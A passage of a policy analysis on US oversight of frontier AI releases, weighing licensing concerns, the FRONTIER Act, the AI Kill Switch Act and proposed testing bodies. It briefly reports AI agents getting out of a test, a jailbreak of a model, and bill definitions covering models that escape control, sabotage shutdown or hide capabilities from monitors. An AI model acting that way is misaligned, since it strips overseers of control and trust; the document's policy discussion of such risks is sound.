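| Workable test | Fairly good, though weak on stealth and real defences | Weak, because tests use substitutes for the real harm | Can confirm an attack but not predict one | Weak, because the pace depends on the whole laboratory |
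| Separable from ordinary use | Easier to filter than to remove | Partly, by leaving out specialist knowledge | Poorly, because it draws on general mathematics | Hardly at all |
| Few legitimate users who need it at once | No, defenders need it | Yes | Fairly few, but delay slows the search for weak codes | No, developers use it every day |
| No equal already freely available | For some months | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain, but outsiders also lack the computing power |
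| Where to intervene | Before public release | Before release and when someone orders DNA | When someone reports or discloses a finding | Inside the laboratory |

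## Risks of overreach and the rules proposed against them

Each capability officials add to their list gives them another reason to see a model before the public does. The June executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement, which would make companies get the government's permission before releasing a model. Within weeks, critics on the left and the right argued that the United States had such a requirement anyway.

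### Whether companies already need permission

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy work at the Center for American Progress, makes the fullest version of the charge. Conner argues that several steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. In Conner's account, the president has taken control, without a statute, of the standards new models must meet, the list of people who get them early and the date when everyone else does. In an October article on the legal site Lawfare, Conner listed basic questions that the unpublished framework leaves open, including who has access to the framework.

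On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the June order as creating an involuntary preapproval system in practice. On 8 May, before the order was issued, Lyons (2026) of the conservative American Enterprise Institute argued against government approval of models in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*.

The charge fits GPT-5.6 well, because OpenAI held the model back at officials' request and reportedly waited for their approval before releasing it to everyone. It fits other releases less well, since the White House did not object when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and no published rule punishes a company for skipping the review. The best test would be a company that refused a request. Anthropic came closest, if officials are right that it would not fix or withdraw Fable 5, and it received an export order.

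If this is licensing, it lacks the usual protections. A drug company whose application fails, for example, learns why and can appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the action against Anthropic "the worst version" of a licensing regime, because it was arbitrary and came after the release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the executive order as typical of an administration that prefers broad discretion to ordinary rulemaking. By the end of June, some people in the industry wanted Biden-style regulation back, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

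*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, praises the order's benchmark as a foundation for a workable mandatory system.

### The case for a power to act quickly

Suppose a company announces that it will publish a model's weights tomorrow, and testers have just watched the model break into fully patched phones. A new law would take months, and a lawsuit would come after the weights had spread. Officials who can only make requests could not stop the release if the company refused.

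Several critics of the administration accept some government power to restrict AI models. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily and concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. Anthropic also accepts a government power to block unsafe releases. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants an agency modelled on the aviation regulator that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

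Lyons thinks companies will mostly police themselves, as Anthropic did when it held back Mythos Preview, and that lawsuits over actual harm will deal with those that don't. But Anthropic's restraint did not stop OpenAI from opening a comparable model to the public within weeks. Lawsuits are also a poor remedy for hacking, because a hospital that loses its files to an attacker can rarely prove which model wrote the exploit.

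Lyons is more convincing about government certificates of safety. A model can respond to a nearly infinite range of inputs, so no test can show that it is safe, and a certificate could make people careless. This argument is weaker against an emergency power, because officials would only have to show that a model is dangerous, and a working exploit is good evidence of that.

A purpose-built power might even reduce overreach, because Congress could write limits into it that export law lacks.

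### Two bills for emergency orders

Members of both parties introduced two bills on 23 July 2026 that would create such a power. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

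- The model gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be a crime such as theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An order could apply to particular users or purposes, or only while a specified safeguard is missing. Commerce could therefore require a company to block requests for exploits without restricting other people's uses, such as translation and spreadsheets, which would be difficult under export law.

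The bill is less clear about a model that only matches what people can already download. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", so an American model no better than GLM-5.3 might fall outside the bill. But a separate exception for public information applies only when the information is available from something other than an AI model. Ball's threshold would settle this case, which the bill leaves open to legal interpretation.

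The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, responds to incidents rather than to a measured capability. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million. They would have to be able to shut their systems down. After a covered incident, the Homeland Security Secretary, acting through CISA, could order them to do so or to take a milder step. Covered incidents include sabotage of a shutdown, hiding a capability from a monitor, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage.

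The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in and to the awkward use of export law against Anthropic's models. Neither event would clearly trigger it. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* notes that the bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were in a test. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents got out, but the bill's text leaves this unclear. The jailbreak of Fable 5 was misuse by people and caused no known damage.

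LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the first bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 9917 (119th) Legislative Design* lists the second as before the House Homeland Security Committee. In August, Lieu urged Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act by the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law by then.

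### A scope that widens

Oversight can widen without anyone deciding to widen it, because new coding models may all eventually exceed a fixed hacking threshold. Officials can also widen it on purpose. The August framework reportedly refers to "national security risks" in general, and the NSA's reported request to pause codebreaking research did not concern a release.

The scope of Germany's new AI institute is similarly uncertain, and LawAI, a legal research group, calls it the most consequential open question about the institute. The German National Security Council seems to have had mainly cybersecurity in mind. However, the institute's first team is to combine security work from the BSI, the cybersecurity agency, with safety work from the Federal Network Agency, and a state secretary has since spoken of a broader scope. A wide remit does little harm to companies if the institute only does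 research. It would matter much more if the institute later gained powers over releases, because it could then use a power that lawmakers granted for hacking in other fields within its remit.

A statute that names the capability would prevent this. It might cover a model that, without safeguards, can build working exploits for fully patched, widely used software with no human help. Officials could study other capabilities but could not delay a model because of them. Ball's plan comes closest to such a statute. The statute would also have to limit what officials may do with a covered model, in case it eventually covers every leading model.

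Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would redefine the covered companies and systems every year, so the scope could grow without another vote in Congress. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let officials raise its thresholds for computing and money but never lower them. This is a strong guard against expansion, but the thresholds are a poor measure of danger. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. Officials could not extend the act to such a model, however capable it was at hacking.

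The best objection to naming capabilities in a statute is that Congress is slow, and a new danger could develop as quickly as AI's hacking skill did. Congress could let officials add capabilities themselves, but each addition would lapse after six months unless Congress approved it.

### Requests backed by threats

An official who asks a company to delay a release does not need to mention a penalty. The company's lawyers know that the government can restrict a model's export, stop buying the company's products and label the company a supply chain risk, because the government did all three to Anthropic in 2026.

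The FRONTIER Act contains an unusually strong rule against this. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. The rule covers actions with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, which might include a threatening phone call, though the developer would have to prove what the call meant.

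But officials could avoid the rule by citing a different legal basis. Lutnick's June letter cited provisions on foreign military intelligence and emerging technology, and a future secretary could send a similar letter. The Center for American Progress's proposal handles this problem better because it would require disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override for any restriction, whichever law officials use.

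Another protection is a deadline after which the company may release its model. Officials might have five working days to say whether a model is covered and 30 days to test it. If they had issued no written order by then, the company could go ahead. Under a similar rule in American drug regulation, a company may generally start early trials in people 30 days after applying unless the regulator objects. The June order sets no such deadline.

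An agency with too few testers could get around the deadline by objecting to every model it had not finished testing. CAISI's small budget makes this a serious worry.

### Favours and punishment

Control over release dates could be used to help or hurt a company. The Center for American Progress describes a scenario in which a president holds back one company's model while approving a rival's, perhaps because the president's family has invested in the rival. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that officials would use approval to influence models' answers. A developer might have to explain why its model's answers conflict with federal policy before it could sell the model.

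With published criteria, two companies with the same test results should get the same decision. The government could publish the skills it tests, the pass mark and the conditions for lifting a restriction while keeping the individual questions classified. If the government also gives written reasons for a decision, a court can compare them with the evidence.

The FRONTIER Act guards fairly well against overreach. A final order must state the facts and reasons behind it, the criteria for lifting it and any fix that would remove the danger. The developer can ask for a hearing, where it sees the information the Commerce Secretary relied on and the Secretary has to show adequate evidence. Under these rules, Anthropic would have known in June what the government wanted it to repair.

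However, the Secretary can overrule the act's technical chief, a new Under Secretary for AI Security. The act also requires publication of only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. If a company gave in during the first few weeks, the public might never see the terms. Congress would still get a copy of the order within three days.

Courts may offer less protection against overreach than they appear to. Under the act, a judge could set aside a final order only if it was unreasonable or otherwise unlawful, and judges often defer to the government on national security. Companies that depend on federal contracts may also prefer not to sue. Anthropic fought the Pentagon but left it to one of its customers to challenge the export order.

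The First Amendment could require stronger protections for some models. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing of weights should include these protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Thorlin (2026) thinks, in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. A licensing system would have the best chance of surviving a challenge if decisions were quick, courts reviewed them promptly and the government bore the burden of proof.

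### Security agencies that keep models for themselves

Agencies that hack have a reason to prolong a restriction, so the obvious rule is to keep the people who test models separate from those agencies.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a small group of intelligence officers with clearances tell testers about current threats. The government would not write the tests. Rules written before the first classified finding would determine which results the public sees, which go only to the developer and which stay secret. Nguyen is a former NSA chief AI officer, which gives the proposal some credibility.

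Both bills give the decision to a civilian department, Commerce in one and Homeland Security in the other. Neither stops the NSA from receiving models under the June order and using them for its own operations. The FRONTIER Act also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

The main argument against separation is that civilian testers lack the NSA's expertise and might approve a model because they have never seen the kind of attack it makes possible. Nguyen and colleagues add that a body with early access to every laboratory's models would be a major target for foreign spies, and a separate civilian tester would give them one more place to steal from. The NSA could address both concerns by advising the testers and helping to protect them, without deciding when a model goes on sale.

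### An advantage for large companies

Lyons argues that approval rules protect established companies because they can afford the cost. A $5 million review would cost 0.1% of a year's revenue for a company that earns $5 billion and 10% for one that earns $50 million. The smaller company may also run out of money while it waits for approval. Lyons quotes the economist Harold Demsetz, who said that utilities often sought regulation "because of the inconvenience of competition".

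The usual remedy is to exempt smaller developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, any developer above the compute threshold must publish a report on each new model. A developer must also publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit if, over three years, it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Developers that reach $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also undergo continuous outside assessment.

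A developer's spending and revenue are an imperfect guide to how dangerous its models are. A laboratory that had spent $8 billion but sold almost nothing would escape the audit, which applies only to developers that meet both the spending and revenue conditions, although emergency orders could still apply to it. A small company might also build an excellent hacking model from a larger company's open weights. The government could address both problems by testing any model that did well on a cheap public screening test, and paying for the further tests when the developer is small. Taxpayers would bear the cost, but start-ups would not need an exemption to avoid bankruptcy.

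### A temporary power that never ends

The export order had no end date. The FRONTIER Act would limit a provisional order to 45 days, and a final order to 90. If the act had been in force on 12 June, the limits would have worked as follows:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce issues a provisional order |
| 15 June | Congress has a copy by now |
| 22 June | Last day for Anthropic to ask for a hearing |
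| 22 July | Commerce must have decided, if Anthropic asked on the last day |
| 27 July | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| Late October | A final order issued at the end of July lapses unless Commerce renews it |

No court could review the provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on a claim that the act itself was unconstitutional. The actual controls lasted 18 days, so they could have begun and ended without a judge reviewing them. The Kill Switch Act would let a company go to the federal appeals court in Washington immediately, but its orders never expire. If Homeland Security doesn't answer a company's request for reconsideration within five days, the request counts as denied.

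Commerce could also renew a final order as often as it liked, provided it made a new finding each time. A new finding may be easy to make, because a model that can build exploits in July can still build them in October. Renewal can become routine, as it did with the national emergency over Iran, which President Carter declared in 1979 and presidents were still renewing more than 40 years later.

Officials who want a renewal should have to show that more time would achieve something, for example that hospitals are still installing patches for flaws the model found. Congress could require its own vote after the second renewal. The best objection to a firm limit is that a model may still be dangerous on the last day. But if nine months of patching and work on safeguards have not helped, officials need a lasting policy for that kind of model, and Congress is the right body to write one.

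### Who should do the testing

Much of this depends on testers whom both companies and the public trust. Ball wants private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to share the work with CAISI. He has declared a tie to Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this approach.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would each hire a verification organisation that the Commerce Department had licensed as independent of the AI industry. The organisation would have access to the developer's records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. It could lose its licence if models it had verified proved too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

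The weakness is that each developer picks and pays the verification organisation that examines it. Probably fewer than ten companies are large enough to need a verification organisation, so losing a single client could ruin one. Injured people could sue the organisation only for wilful misconduct. Commerce could reduce the pressure to please clients by assigning organisations to developers and collecting the fees itself.

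Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a single AI standards body in July. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he argues that AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities is probably only a few years away. The body would be based on FINRA, a nonprofit that polices American stockbrokers, is funded by them and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that companies would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Companies would later have to participate to sell a model in the United States. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* adds that less advanced models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

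Leading AI companies would fund the body, and its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. Peers reports in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that rival executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, praised the plan. Their support makes the plan easier to start, but Lyons would also predict such support if the plan suited large companies.

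Three days after Hassabis published the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The SEC would oversee this body too, according to Bloomberg's report as cited in Fortune (2026). The SEC knows how to supervise a self-regulator but has no special knowledge of hacking. The legal model is also not fully settled, because in 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI body might likewise need a government decision before it could block a model.

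Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. They propose that money from outside the industry pay for writing the standards, AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions run the evaluations. Companies would also have to commit funding and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

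A stronger CAISI would avoid the conflict over fees. The James Madison Institute prefers CAISI's existing voluntary tests to any approval system, and Obernolte wants to write the centre into law and give it a much larger budget. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and the administration has already interfered with its leadership and reportedly with its publications. CAISI would need secure funding and a director who could be fired only for misconduct, though the Supreme Court has been increasingly hostile to such protection.

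A protected CAISI seems the best body to set the test for a hacking threshold, because the pass mark is a public decision. Private organisations could run many of the tests, and CAISI could repeat a random sample.

The table scores the two government actions in June, Ball's plan and the two bills against the rules. The scores for the FRONTIER Act apply to its emergency orders.

| Rule | Executive order | Export order | Ball's plan | FRONTIER Act | Kill Switch Act |
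|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A statute names the capability | Partly: names hacking, but is not a statute | No: covers whole models | Partly: names finding flaws, but is not a statute | Partly: lists several dangers | No: responds to incidents |
| Published criteria | No | No | Partly: ties the minimum threshold to open models, but leaves the weights open | Partly: broad definitions | Partly: public list of incidents, but coverage changes yearly |
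| Release allowed after a deadline | On paper: no power to block | No | Partly: the threshold rises, but on no fixed date | Yes, when an order lapses | No |
| Written reasons for the company | No | No | Not specified | Yes | Not required |
| Court review | No | Doubtful | Not specified | Yes, but only of final orders | Yes, at once |
| Expiry date | Only for early access: 30 days | No | Meant for a few months, with no fixed end | Yes, but renewable without limit | No |
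| Testers separate from attackers | No: the NSA has the main role | Unclear: Commerce credits CAISI | Partly: intelligence agencies help write the tests | Mostly: Commerce and private bodies | Mostly: CISA decides |
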